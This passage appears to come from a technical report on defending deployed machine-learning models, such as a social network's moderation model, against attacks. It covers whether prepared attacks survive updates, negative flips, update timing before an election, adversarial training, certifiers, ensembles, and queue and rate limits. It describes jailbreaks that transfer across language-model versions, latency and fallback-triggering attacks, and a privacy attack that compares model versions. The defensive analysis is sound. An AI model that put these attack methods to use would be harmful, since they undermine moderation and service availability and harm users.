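| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2019 | 82% | 26% | 68% |
| ViT-16 | 2020 | 83% | 57% | 31% |

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that the attack became nearly ineffective against later models. That seems too strong, since ViT-16 still lost almost a third of its accuracy. The attack also didn't weaken steadily. The 2019 model in the table did much worse than the 2018 one, although both use the ResNeXt-101 design, so the attack's age alone doesn't explain the results.

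The team mainly studied software that alters people's photographs before they post them, so that face-recognition systems trained on the photographs can't identify them. One program, Fawkes, came out in July 2020 and failed against a face-recognition model published in March 2021. The team argues that whoever commits first is at a disadvantage. Users can't change a photograph once a company has copied it, but the company can switch to a better model at any time. In evasion attacks, the operator normally commits to a model first and the attacker adapts to it. An attacker who stores an attack for months loses that advantage unless they keep testing the attack.

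A monthly update usually changes a model much less than five years of research does. The smallest possible update is retraining the same model from a different random starting point. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that attacks prepared on one such copy worked less often on another but remained effective. An attacker who trained several copies could prepare attacks that worked almost as well as ones made on the target. Retraining on the same data therefore gives the operator little protection.

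Larger changes to the model have mixed results against stored attacks. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attack prepared on one self-driving model worked on a different one about as well as if the attacker had known the target's weights, even after the target had received further training. The two models differed in several parts but processed images with the same kind of network. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested attacks on models that compare satellite pictures taken on different dates. The attacks succeeded 88% of the time on the model they were made for and 4% on average on other models. The highest success rate on another model was 27%, between two models that shared an image-processing network. Replacing that network may therefore do more to stop stored attacks than further training.

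A more robust version can help an attacker prepare. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 model designs and found that attacks made on models trained to resist attack transferred better to other models than attacks made on ordinary ones. The paper compared different designs rather than successive versions of one model, but an attack prepared on a robust version may well keep working through updates for longer than one prepared on a weak version.

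There is less evidence on language models, and most of it concerns jailbreaks. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on earlier versions of xAI's Grok often worked on later ones with minimal changes, but gives no success rates. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness can fall as well as rise between versions. Its attacks drew 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,282 from the later Fable 5.1, even though the second test used half as many kinds of attack. These are counts rather than success rates, but they support the study's advice to test each new version.

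Updating the model also doesn't fix weaknesses outside it. The memory attack on language-model servers exploited two rules in the program that schedules requests, so it would probably work on any model the program runs.

### Building versions that differ on purpose

An operator can try to make each version of the model fail on different inputs. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) add a different set of artificial images, unrelated to the task, to each version's training data. Each version then learns different irrelevant features, so an attack that exploits one version's features is less likely to work on the next.

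The team trained 50 versions for each of three tasks and chose a sequence of eight. At each step, they picked the version that best resisted attacks built on all the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, this reduced ordinary accuracy only from 92.1% to 91.4%. Training 50 versions takes about 50 times as much computation as training one, but the operator can do it in advance and keep the spare versions ready.

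An attack that worked on one version worked on another 19% of the time on CIFAR-10, 13% of the time on photographs of skin lesions and 2% of the time on faces. An attacker who used all seven earlier CIFAR-10 versions together succeeded against the eighth 75.2% of the time. A filter that recognises attacks made on earlier versions cut this to 22.5%. The attacker in these tests had every earlier version's weights, so an attacker with only query access would probably do worse. Still, the gap between 19% and 75% suggests that deliberately varying the versions protects less against an attacker who has studied every release than against one who has studied only one.

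### Negative flips

An update can also create weaknesses such as negative flips, which are inputs that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *FlipGuard* (2024) traces the term to 2021 research on image classifiers.

Average accuracy can hide many flips. Suppose the social network's new version lowers the error rate from 2% to 1.5%. It might do so by correcting mistakes on 1.2% of posts while making new ones on 0.7%. It would then misjudge about 60,000 posts a day that the old version judged correctly.

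Language models have this problem too. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% in some updates, partly because on tasks such as summarising, even a small drop in the score counted as a flip. Flips were more common when the new version was only slightly better than the old one, which is a problem for an operator who releases many small improvements. The flips are also hard to locate, because no single warning sign works everywhere, according to the title of *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026).

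In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in resistance to attack. They compared seven CIFAR-10 models that other researchers had trained to be robust, and tried to alter each image so that each model would misclassify it. Even when the new model was more robust on average, between 2% and 6% of images were safe under the old model and vulnerable under the new one.

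The next table shows one of these updates. Angioni and colleagues also tried two methods of extra training that keep the new model close to the old one wherever the old one was right. One uses only ordinary images, and the other, which they propose, also uses attacked images.

| | Old model | New model | New model, trained to avoid ordinary flips | New model, trained to avoid both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
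| Errors on ordinary images | 14.66% | 12.89% | 6.77% | 11.25% |
| Ordinary negative flips | – | 3.34% | 1.20% | 2.30% |
| Errors under attack | 41.55% | 40.65% | 66.10% | 40.45% |
| Images newly vulnerable to attack | – | 6.30% | 26.10% | 6.00% |

The plain update made 6.3% of images newly vulnerable and protected another 7.2%, for a net gain of less than one percentage point. Training to avoid ordinary flips reduced them but badly damaged robustness. An operator who checked only ordinary accuracy would have considered the resulting model the best of the three new ones. The paper's own method prevented this damage but barely reduced the number of newly vulnerable images.

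By the same figures, an attacker who prepares again after the update could still exploit about 83% of the images that were vulnerable under the old model. The team searched for alterations afresh on each model, so the attacker might need a different alteration for the same image. These searches used the models' weights, so someone with only query access might find fewer vulnerable images.

An attacker gains little by resubmitting posts that the old version blocked, because the new version is usually less likely to misjudge a post that the old one judged correctly than a post it has never seen. The bigger danger is that an attack the operator has already fixed starts working again. The operator can guard against this by keeping every known attack and trying it on each new version before release. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a similar test with 726 attack prompts and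 eight model releases.

### How much of the time an attacker is ready

None of the published models described here allows for weaknesses that sometimes survive an update, so here is a simple one made for the moderation example. Let a be the time an attacker needs to prepare against a new version, d the time between updates, and t the probability that an old attack still works after an update. Assume that d is at least a, that the attacker notices each update immediately, and that they don't use the attack while waiting.

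If the old attack survives, the attacker is ready for the whole interval. If it doesn't, they spend a days preparing and are ready for the remaining d − a. The fraction of time during which they have a working attack is therefore

t + (1 − t) × (1 − a/d)

The attacker on the social network needs two days to prepare. Suppose t is 0.3, which is a guess, but not far from the 19% that Ding and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 or the 31% for ViT-16. The attacker then has a working attack 95% of the time with updates every 30 days, 80% with weekly updates, and 30% with updates every two days.

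Each update gives the operator an average of (1 − t) × a days without a working attack, or 1.4 days here. Making old attacks less likely to survive an update helps little at ordinary update rates. Even if every update destroyed every old attack, an attacker facing weekly updates would have a working attack 71% of the time, because they could prepare a new one after each update.

Slowing down the attacker's preparation can help more. Only the ratio of a to d matters, so if rate limits or query monitoring doubled the preparation time to four days, the effect would be the same as updating twice as often. The attacker would then be ready 60% of the time under weekly updates. If better search methods instead halved the preparation time, the operator would have to update twice as often to compensate.

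The mathematical model assumes that the attacker has only one method. If the attacker had five, each with an independent 30% chance of surviving an update, the chance that at least one survived would be 83%. The real figure would probably be lower, because methods that exploit the same weakness would tend to fail together. But an update is still much less likely to stop an attacker whose methods exploit different weaknesses.

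### Comparison with FlipIt

Computer security researchers have studied a similar problem with FlipIt, a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a password. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) describes the periodic version of the game, then extends it to dishonest employees. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, at a cost. Neither player knows who is in control until making a move. Each player moves at regular intervals, starting at a random time.

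Let α be how often the defender moves and β how often the attacker does. If the defender moves less often, the chance of a defender's move between two of the attacker's is α/β. The defender then keeps control for half of that gap on average, so the defender's share of the time is

α / (2β)

If the defender moves more often than the attacker, the defender is in control for a share 1 − β/(2α) of the time, where α is the defender's rate of moves and β is the attacker's. If instead the defender changes a password every seven days and the attacker steals it every two, the defender is in control for one-seventh of the time and the attacker for 86%.

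| Days between updates | Attacker ready if 30% of attacks survive | Attacker ready if none survive | Attacker's share in FlipIt, moving every two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 93% | 97% |
| 7 | 80% | 71% | 86% |
| 2 | 30% | 0% | 50% |

The FlipIt figures are higher because the attacker's move takes effect immediately. In FlipIt, the attacker regains control one day after each update on average, whereas the attacker on the social network needs two days. FlipIt also assumes that an update always removes the attacker, as changing a stolen password does, but an AI operator can't be sure of that.

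Suppose a move in the game costs the defender four times as much as it costs the attacker. When neither side can gain by changing how often it moves, the defender is in control only an eighth of the time and spends as much on moves as that control is worth. Training and testing a model usually costs far more than a few hundred queries, so an operator probably can't win by updating alone.

*When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) studies a variant closer to the moderation example. The attacker starts work right after each update and needs a random amount of time to succeed. If that time is fixed and t is 0, the attacker is ready for the same share of the time as in the formula above. The paper also shows how a defender can learn the best interval from past attacks without knowing in advance how long attacks take. The defender learns more from a longer interval, because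 a quick update may come before the attack has succeeded. The method suits an operator who sees frequent attacks, such as a social network dealing with stolen accounts. It works badly against someone who prepares quietly for one date, because there are no past attacks to learn from.

### Frequent updates bring the strike forward

An attacker who expects to lose an attack soon has less reason to save it. Axelrod and Iliev's stakes model quantifies this effect. In this example, the stakes come from their skewed die, whose six equally likely faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The discount rate is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence, so using an attack halves its chance of surviving to the next period. If a period is one month and 30% of attacks survive an update, each level of persistence corresponds roughly to an update interval.

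| Persistence | Roughly how often the operator updates | Lowest stakes at which the attacker strikes | Value of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Never | 16 | 32 |
| 0.8 | Every five months | 8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | Every 16 days | 1 | 11 |

Updating the model every 16 days instead of never cuts the attack's value by about two-thirds. It also makes the attacker strike at the first opportunity instead of waiting for one of the two most valuable faces. An operator who starts updating more often may therefore see more attacks at first, even though the change is working. Early strikes also help the operator by revealing the method when less is at stake.

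Even very frequent updates can't reduce the attack's value below 10.5, the average of the six faces, because an attacker with a working attack can use it immediately. The calculation assumes that the attacker can't replace a lost attack, so it applies best to attacks that took a long time to find.

### What frequent updates cost

Suppose a working attack causes a fixed amount of harm each day, as it would if the attacker used it constantly. Each update prevents 1.4 days of that harm on average, so it is worth making only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Because every update has the same benefit, the operator should update every two days if one update is worthwhile, and otherwise should never update for this reason. Zheng and colleagues' version has random attack times, which can make a longer interval the best choice. If the attacker is saving the attack for one date, the timing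 of the last update before that date matters much more than this calculation.

Frequent updates require more work than training alone. The social network takes seven days to train and test each version, so releasing one every two days would mean preparing three or four at once, and a problem found late in one might affect the others. Cutting the tests to two days would save work but let more negative flips through. Reviewers would also have to learn each new version's typical mistakes, and the alarm for a rising error rate would need a new baseline each time.

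If a model learns from its users, every update gives an attacker another chance to attack it. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) found that language models which kept learning during a conversation complied with harmful requests more often than frozen copies did. Frequent retraining also lets someone who files false complaints find out sooner whether the complaints worked. The operator can avoid both problems by updating from data that outsiders don't control.

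Comparing versions can also reveal private information. *Timing is Everything* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that sends the same text or picture to successive versions of a model and uses changes in their confidence to infer when that item entered and left the training data. In the paper's example, a person asks a chatbot many health questions while ill and later requests their deletion, so the dates would reveal when the person was ill. The attacker needs only to query the model and see its confidence scores, and to have some other data for practice.

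Fu and colleagues measured the attack with an F1 score, which combines the share of inferred dates that are right with the share of true dates the attack finds. With access to every version of a small language model, the attack scored 90%. The score fell to 73% when the attacker could query only half of the versions, and to 48% with a quarter. Rounding the outputs to 4 bits reduced the score to 63%. An attacker who misses some releases learns much less, but frequent releases give a patient attacker more versions to compare.

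Some operators keep old versions available. Fu and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers dated versions of its models, which customers can keep using after a newer version comes out. This protects customers from negative flips, but it also makes it easier for attackers to compare old and new versions, and gives them a target that doesn't change. An attack on a customer who stays with an old version keeps working through every update until the operator withdraws that version.

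### Regular, random and staggered updates

An attacker can use a regular update schedule to know when to prepare. *QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) explains that in the security game FlipIt, the best response to a defender who moves regularly is to move immediately afterwards. Their learning program discovered this strategy without knowing the schedule in advance. If the gaps between updates are random and memoryless, knowing when the last update happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next one.

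In the moderation example, however, random updates are slightly worse on average. If updates come at memoryless times, every seven days on average, and each one makes the attacker start preparing again, the attacker is ready 81% of the time instead of 80%. If they come every two days on average, the attacker is ready 45% of the time instead of 30%. An update delays the attacker by at most two days, so some of that delay is lost when the next update comes too soon, and waiting longer than two days for the next update doesn't add any.

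Random timing also hides less from an attacker on a social network than it does in FlipIt, because a few test posts may reveal that the model has changed. Its main benefit is that the attacker can't be sure a method will still work at the time of a planned attack. The operator can get some of that benefit more easily by updating on a regular but unannounced schedule and occasionally moving an update by a few days.

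Operators often stagger a release, giving the new version to a small group first so they can catch negative flips and other mistakes before most users encounter them. But the attacker may have an account in that group. If the release takes three days to reach everyone and a new attack takes two days to prepare, the attacker can have one ready before the last users have switched. To keep the update's full benefit against this attacker, the operator would have to finish the release in less time than an attack takes to prepare.

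An operator can also always run two versions of the model and update them at different times. An attack made for one version then fails on the traffic handled by the other, unless it works on both. This makes a complete failure less likely, but the operator must test and monitor two models, and each version is in use for longer if the total number of updates stays the same.

### The last update before an election

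For an attacker who wants to strike on a particular day, readiness depends on the time since the last update, not on the monthly average. If at least two days have passed, the attacker in the moderation example is certain to be ready. Otherwise, the attacker is ready only if the old attack still works after the update, which has a 30% chance.

The social network normally releases versions on days 0, 30 and 60, and the election is on day 40. On that schedule, the attacker has a working method by day 32 at the latest. If the operator moves the day-30 release to the evening of day 39, the attacker has a 30% chance of being ready on election day. That single update therefore protects election day as well as updating every two days for months would. With a random weekly schedule, the attacker would have an 81% chance of being ready.

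The operator can train the new version early and still release it on day 39, because the protection comes from keeping that version away from the attacker until then. If the operator stops collecting data on day 23, as originally planned, it has 16 days for training and testing instead of seven. But the model then learns nothing from the last two weeks of the campaign, when new false claims may appear.

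During the wait, the operator can run the new version on copies of real posts without acting on its answers. Outsiders never see those answers, so they can't use them to prepare an attack against the new version. Reviewers can concentrate on posts where the two versions disagree, since every negative flip will be among them. If the versions disagree on 2% of posts, that is 172,800 a day, so the reviewers would need to sample them or check only posts about voting.

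Shortly before an important date such as an election, an operator would do better to make one last, well-tested update and then freeze the model immediately than to freeze all changes well in advance. An early freeze prevents new negative flips, but starting it two weeks early gives the attacker two weeks with a model that won't change. The operator should still allow emergency fixes during the freeze, because otherwise a working attack could continue until the polls close.

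Releasing the update late is also risky. If the new version fails under real traffic, the staff have one night to notice and go back to the old one, which the attacker may already know how to defeat. An attacker who learns of the plan could also strike on day 38, when false claims about polling hours can still mislead people. The update protects election day only if preparing a new attack takes longer than the voting. If an attacker needed six hours to prepare instead of two days, a midnight update would protect the network only until six in the morning.

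For events that last weeks, such as a holiday shopping season, a single update protects the model for two days at most. The operator could time the update for the busiest part of the season, or hold several versions in reserve and release them one after another.

A reserve version is also useful on election day. Suppose the alarm sounds two minutes after the strike begins and the operator switches versions within another ten. In this example, there is a 70% chance that the attack fails on the reserve version. If it does, about 7,200 false posts get through, compared with 145,000 if the staff need four hours to find and fix the cause. The attacker then needs two days to prepare again, and the vote will be over by then. If the attack also works on the reserve version, the operator has lost only ten minutes but still has to find the cause.

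## How much do robust models, work limits and fallbacks reduce the harm?

Besides updating the model, operators can make it harder to fool, limit how much work one request can cause, and decide beforehand what the system will do when the model fails.

### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average loss on the training data as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same for the worst altered version of each example. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, write its goal as

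minimise the average over all examples of: max loss(x′, y), for x′ in S(x)

where y is the right answer for the example x, and S(x) is the set of alterations that the training covers. For pictures, S(x) usually contains every version in which no colour value has changed by more than a set limit. The training program can't check them all, so it attacks each picture and trains on the result.

Eykholt and colleagues call this the simplest way to measurably improve a model's accuracy under attack. It usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same set of attacks. The most recent models are from 2024. The table gives averages for three of the leaderboard's four categories, and the last column compares each model with an ordinarily trained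 one of the same or a similar design.

| Images | Largest change allowed | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.031 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 0.016 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of ordinary images right and 75.3% under attack. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of ordinary images right.

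The leaderboard's strongest attacks use the model's parameters, so an attacker with only query access should do worse within the same limits. But those limits are small. With changes of up to 0.05, about three times the ImageNet limit, the label-only search described earlier fooled an adversarially trained model about half the time. Adversarial training also offers little protection against someone who writes a post from scratch, because S(x) contains only small alterations of existing examples.

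A robust model makes extra mistakes every day, although its robustness may matter most on a single day. Suppose adversarial training raised the moderation model's error rate from 2% to 4%. Over a 30-day release, the model would make about 5.2 million extra mistakes, six times the 864,000 false posts in the large election-day attack. If the operator used the robust model only on election day, it would make about 156,000 extra mistakes on other people's posts. If all mistakes count equally, using it that day would be worthwhile as long as it stopped at least 18% of the attacker's posts.

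Similar training can reduce the slowdown from latency attacks. A survey by Gu and colleagues describes an object detector that processed 13 frames a second under attack before the training and 43 after it. For a language model with early exits, the training removed almost all of the slowdown but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 8 to 18 percentage points.

### Testing defences against an attacker who knows about them

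Many defences fail once someone designs an attack for them. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses, and that most of the original evaluations had overestimated accuracy under attack by more than 10 percentage points.

Recent tests of latency defences show the same problem. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against the attack described earlier that floods a shared cloud server with uncertain images. It tried twelve ways of cleaning each image, such as compressing or blurring it, before the small model on the device processed it. An attacker who allowed for the cleaning still got at least 99.8% of images sent to the cloud. These attacks used the small model's parameters, so the defences may work better against an attacker who can only query the model.

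Another cleaning method, which uses an image generator, returned a detector's box count to normal under four latency attacks. None of those attacks was designed to get past the cleaning, so an operator shouldn't rely on this result.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no alteration in S(x) changes the model's answer. Lorenz and colleagues define it as

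C(x) = 1 if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x), and 0 otherwise

where f(x) is the model's answer. Exact checks take too long for large networks, so most certifiers use a faster method that sometimes fails to certify a safe input but never certifies an unsafe one. An operator can run the certifier on test data before release to estimate how often the model's answers are safe from small alterations. It can also run the certifier on each live input and use a fallback whenever the proof fails.

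Randomised smoothing instead adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Its guarantees hold with high probability. The original method uses 100 copies for each answer, which would mean 10,000 classifications a second on the social network.

A certificate guarantees that the model gives the same answer for every small alteration of an input, whether or not that answer is right. An attacker who finds a certified input that the model gets wrong can therefore make many slightly different copies that it also gets wrong, and these would get past a rule that blocks only exact copies.

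### The objection to fixed models

Goodfellow argues that no fixed model, even an adversarially trained or certified one, is secure against an attacker who can find one unaltered input that the model gets wrong and submit it repeatedly. These defences reduce the number of inputs that an attacker can alter to cause a mistake, but they don't remove mistakes on unaltered inputs and often add some.

Robust models can make the attacker's search easier because they can make more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model gets 0.5% of images wrong, so an attacker needs 200 tries on average to find a mistake. The most robust model gets 6.4% wrong, which reduces the average to about 16 tries. Letting a model refuse to answer when it is unsure lowers the error rate, but the attack still works unless the rate reaches zero.

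Goodfellow proposes models that keep changing while in use. He offers only simple examples and expects such models to need other defences as well.

### Randomness

A model that answers partly at random changes its behaviour from one query to the next, but this gives a persistent attacker more chances. If it answers a particular input correctly with probability p each time, the chance that it gets all of N copies right is

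p^N

If a randomised model answers an input correctly 99% of the time, the chance that it answers 100 copies correctly is only 37%. An attacker who sends 100 copies and needs only one wrong answer will therefore probably get it, whereas a model without randomness that answers the input correctly would do so for every copy. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found this effect in randomised smoothing in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. As the attacker made more attempts, accuracy fell below that of a version that added the same noise every time.

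They also argue that the protection in such defences does not come from randomness. In randomised smoothing, it came from combining the model's answers to several noisy copies of the input, and with about five or more copies, fixed noise worked about as well as random noise.

Their results for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove it, are less clear-cut. DiffPure got 88% of attacked images right with fresh noise each time and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and cycling through three gave the same result as fresh noise. Changing the noise therefore helped even when the changes weren't random, which offers some support for Goodfellow's idea. An attacker who knew the three patterns could probably do better by preparing for all of them.

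Randomness can make an attack harder to prepare, because the attacker can't easily tell whether an alteration helped or the model answered differently by chance. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that randomness hinders attackers who search for a working alteration by querying the model. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, also reports that extra randomness made spam filters and intrusion detectors more robust. To stop an attacker from resubmitting the same post until the model errs, an operator could calculate the noise from the input and a secret number, so that identical posts always get the same answer. The attacker would then have to change the post slightly before each new try.

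### Memory

As an example of a changing model, Goodfellow describes one that stores every input and doesn't classify repeats. The repeated-mistake attack then can't raise the model's error rate above its ordinary level.

This is particularly effective against a timed attack because the attacker can't reuse a post after testing it on the live model. An attacker on the social network would have to use posts that the model had never judged. If the model wrongly allowed 2% of them, about 17,000 of the 864,000 would get through.

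The attacker can get around this by changing each copy slightly, which forces the operator to reject near matches as well. An attacker with a copy of the model can also work offline to collect many different inputs that the model gets wrong, then use each one once. Goodfellow points out that this would give a 100% error rate again.

Refusing repeats would also block many ordinary posts on a social network. A service that has to answer can answer repeats at random, but a moderation model has only two possible answers, so half of the repeated false posts would get through. It would be better to send a post to a reviewer once it has appeared, say, 20 times, and apply the decision to every copy. If the attacker relied on a single post, one review could then stop the whole attack.

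### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the answers of several models, often by majority vote. Suppose an attacker prepares an attack on one of three models, and it has a 19% chance of working on each of the other two, as in the tests of deliberately varied CIFAR-10 versions. If those chances are independent, the attack wins the vote with probability

1 − 0.81² = 34%

If the chance of transfer is 70%, the attack succeeds 91% of the time. An attacker who can query the ensemble can also search directly for inputs that change its final vote. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), an attacker learned how a majority-vote ensemble behaved only by probing it, then produced inputs that closely resembled legitimate ones.

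Combining models can also reduce the accuracy lost through robust training. Of the CIFAR-10 models Bunzel compared under the 0.031 limit, the most accurate on unaltered images, at about 95%, combined a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

None of these changes would stop every attack. Goodfellow suspects that a successful defence will need several parts, and that leaving out any one of them could make it nearly useless. Eykholt and colleagues think researchers expect too much of single defences. In ordinary computer security, several imperfect defences slow an attacker down and give the defender time to react. This view fits timed attacks better than Goodfellow's does, because the attacker needs the model to fail at a particular moment. If the target is an election tomorrow, delaying the attack by two days can be as good as a permanent fix.

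### When many services share one model

If ten social networks use the same moderation model, an attacker may need to prepare only one attack for all of them. If they use ten different models, and an attack prepared for one has a 19% chance of working on each of the others, it works on 2.7 networks on average. If the chance is 70%, it works on 7.3 on average.

Using different models on different networks doesn't necessarily prevent an attack on many of them. An attacker who needs two days to prepare for each network could prepare for ten in 20 days, which still fits between monthly updates. An attacker who only needs to publish a false claim somewhere can choose the network with the weakest model. If all ten networks share a model, by contrast, one fix can protect them all.

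Most of the *JevBreak* additions stopped working when replayed through another interface to the same model, so services that share a model don't always fail under the same attacks. But models with different names may share many weaknesses because they come from the same original model or training data. An operator choosing a reserve model should test whether attacks transfer to it instead of assuming that using another supplier is enough.

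The GateDrain tests suggest that a second model can help. The attack cut the small model's accuracy from 73.1% to 28.8%, but an independently trained, larger model still got 82.4% of nearly the same altered images right, compared with 90.6% of the originals. However, the attacker wasn't trying to fool the larger model, and a direct attack would probably do more damage.

Different models also won't prevent a latency attack from slowing all ten services if they run on the same provider's machines.

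### Limiting work before it happens

A work budget limits how much computation a request may cause. Gu and colleagues stress in their survey that it matters where the operator puts the limit. Limiting what enters an expensive stage reduces the work done there, while limiting what leaves it may help only the stages that follow.

In one test of object detectors, lowering the maximum number of reported boxes from 300 to 10 cut the number reported under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. But the detector applied this limit after merging the boxes, so the merging took as much work as before. A maximum of 10 could also discard real pedestrians or cars on a crowded street.

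TrackShield, a defence against the SlowTrack attack, limits how many objects enter the tracking stage before the program compares them. The limit alone cut tracking time from 140 milliseconds to 13. With two further measures, including the removal of suspected false objects, tracking took 6 milliseconds, and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. But in a test with another tracker, an unprotected earlier step took almost all of the 10.9 seconds spent on tracking. The attacker also hadn't adapted the attack to the defence.

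Capping the length of a language model's answer limits the work of writing the answer, but not the work of reading a long prompt. Telling the model to be brief is a much weaker safeguard, since the model may not follow the instruction.

Hard limits on work apply whether or not an attack is recognised, which is useful because one attack that Gu and colleagues describe got past the tested detectors at least 98.4% of the time. But an attacker can stay within the limit at every stage and still overload the whole system, so the operator also needs to track the total work per request.

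### Capping requests in the queue

In the earlier queue example, ordinary requests took 1 unit of time each, and the attacker replaced 2% of them with requests that took 20. If the operator caps every request at 5 units,

E[S] = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08

E[S²] = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 25 = 1.48

The load at peak is 0.7 × 1.08, or 0.756, and the mean wait is

0.7 × 1.48 / (2 × 0.244) = 2.1

The same calculation gives the mean wait for other limits.

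| Most time one request may take | Load at peak | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.966 | 92 |
| 15 | 0.896 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.826 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.756 | 2.1 |
| No attack | 0.700 | 1.2 |

Even a mild limit of 15 units removes four-fifths of the wait. The attacker can respond by sending more requests. With a limit of 5 units, they would need to replace 9.5% of requests instead of 2% to bring the load back to 0.966, and the mean wait would then be about 34 units. An attack on that scale is easier to notice and costs more.

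The cap also cuts off legitimate long requests. If one ordinary request in 1,000 needs 20 units, its sender gets an incomplete answer or none, and the server wastes the 5 units it has already used. This happens even when nobody is attacking. It affects some customers, such as those who ask a chatbot to write long reports or solve hard problems, far more than others.

An operator can reduce this drawback by applying the tightest limit only when the service is busy, because the same attack does much less harm in quiet periods.

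The operator could also move unfinished requests to a second machine after 5 units. If that machine could continue from the partial work, the attacker's requests would keep it busy only 21% of the time. The attacker could overload the second machine by replacing 10% of all requests, but the longest delays would then affect legitimate long requests rather than all legitimate requests.

### Fallbacks need room for the peak

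A fallback helps against a timed attack only if it can handle the traffic at the moment the attacker chooses. The table gives the fallback capacity the social network would need during the large election-day attack, assuming that a reviewer takes 30 seconds to check a post and that four ordinary posts a second concern voting.

| Fallback | Posts it must handle | What that requires |
|---|---|---|
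| Simpler model for everything | 100 a second | Enough machines for all traffic |
| Human review of posts about voting | 14 a second | 420 reviewers working at once |
| Human review of everything | 100 a second | 3,000 reviewers working at once |
| Holding every post | 100 a second | Storage, and spare capacity afterwards |

The network normally needs 30 reviewers to check one post a second. Even a fallback limited to posts about voting would need 420 reviewers, 14 times the usual number.

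Holding posts creates a backlog. If 100 posts arrive each second, 60,000 are waiting after ten minutes. If the model can judge at most 125 posts a second and new ones keep arriving at the same rate, clearing the backlog takes another 40 minutes.

A simpler fallback model is usually fast enough. In the GateDrain study, the small model took 1.3 milliseconds per image and the large one took 27.4. But the small model got only 74% of ordinary images right, compared with 91% for the large one. An attacker who knows about the fallback may prepare an attack on the simpler model, then use a latency attack to make the operator switch to it.

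### Rate limits by source

Limits on each account are supposed to stop one customer from taking everyone's capacity. Gu and colleagues tested such a limit in simulations of the GateDrain study's shared cloud server, which could process about 36.5 images a second. Each account could send a burst of five images to the cloud and then an average of 0.69 a second.

Ordinary users sent about 11.5 images a second, and the attacker sent 25 more, enough to fill the server. When the attacker used 25 accounts, each sent one image a second to the cloud, so the limit blocked almost a third of them. With 250 accounts, each sent only 0.1 images a second, and none exceeded the limit.

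The team therefore also tried reserving half of the queue for authenticated customers, serving those customers first and, in some tests, capping the total that all unauthenticated users could send. Without the total cap, only 0.1% of authenticated customers' cloud requests took longer than 100 milliseconds, compared with 90.5% for ordinary unauthenticated users.

The total cap reduced the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary users' cloud requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the server rejected 52.1% of legitimate unauthenticated requests, up from 2.8%. The rejected requests got the small model's answer instead, and the estimated accuracy for all ordinary users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

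These figures assume that the attacker has no authenticated accounts, but an attacker on the social network might well buy or steal old, trusted accounts months before the election.

### When the fallback is the target

An attacker may want to trigger the fallback, especially if the fallback stops the service. Lorenz and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data and reduced the share of inputs that a certifier could prove safe by up to 95 percentage points when the attacker's signal was present. The system would then have to send almost every input carrying the signal to its fallback.

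That attack required access to the training data or the model. An outsider who can only query the model could still send many inputs that are naturally hard to certify, but would have to generate all that traffic themselves. In the moderation example, 10 uncertain posts a second would overwhelm reviewers who can check only one a second.

A safe stop can be even easier to exploit. A survey by Gu and colleagues describes an attack that played short phrases resembling safety warnings into a robot's audio input. The attack made the robot stop in up to 98.3% of attempts, without slowing its model. A car that can't see the road should still stop, but an attacker who only wants to block traffic then succeeds.

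Operators can limit this harm by stopping as little as possible. The social network could hold only new posts about voting. It could also exempt election offices, whose accurate announcements would otherwise wait behind the attacker's posts. That exemption would make their accounts more valuable to steal, so the network would have to secure them first.

### Rehearsing a strike

An operator can find many of these problems by staging an attack on a separate copy of the system. The copy should receive traffic recorded during a real peak, because spare capacity at quieter times would hide the worst delays. For the social network, staff could add 10 posts known to be false each second, without showing them to the public. They could then check whether the alarm sounds after about two minutes and whether switching to the reserve version takes ten minutes.

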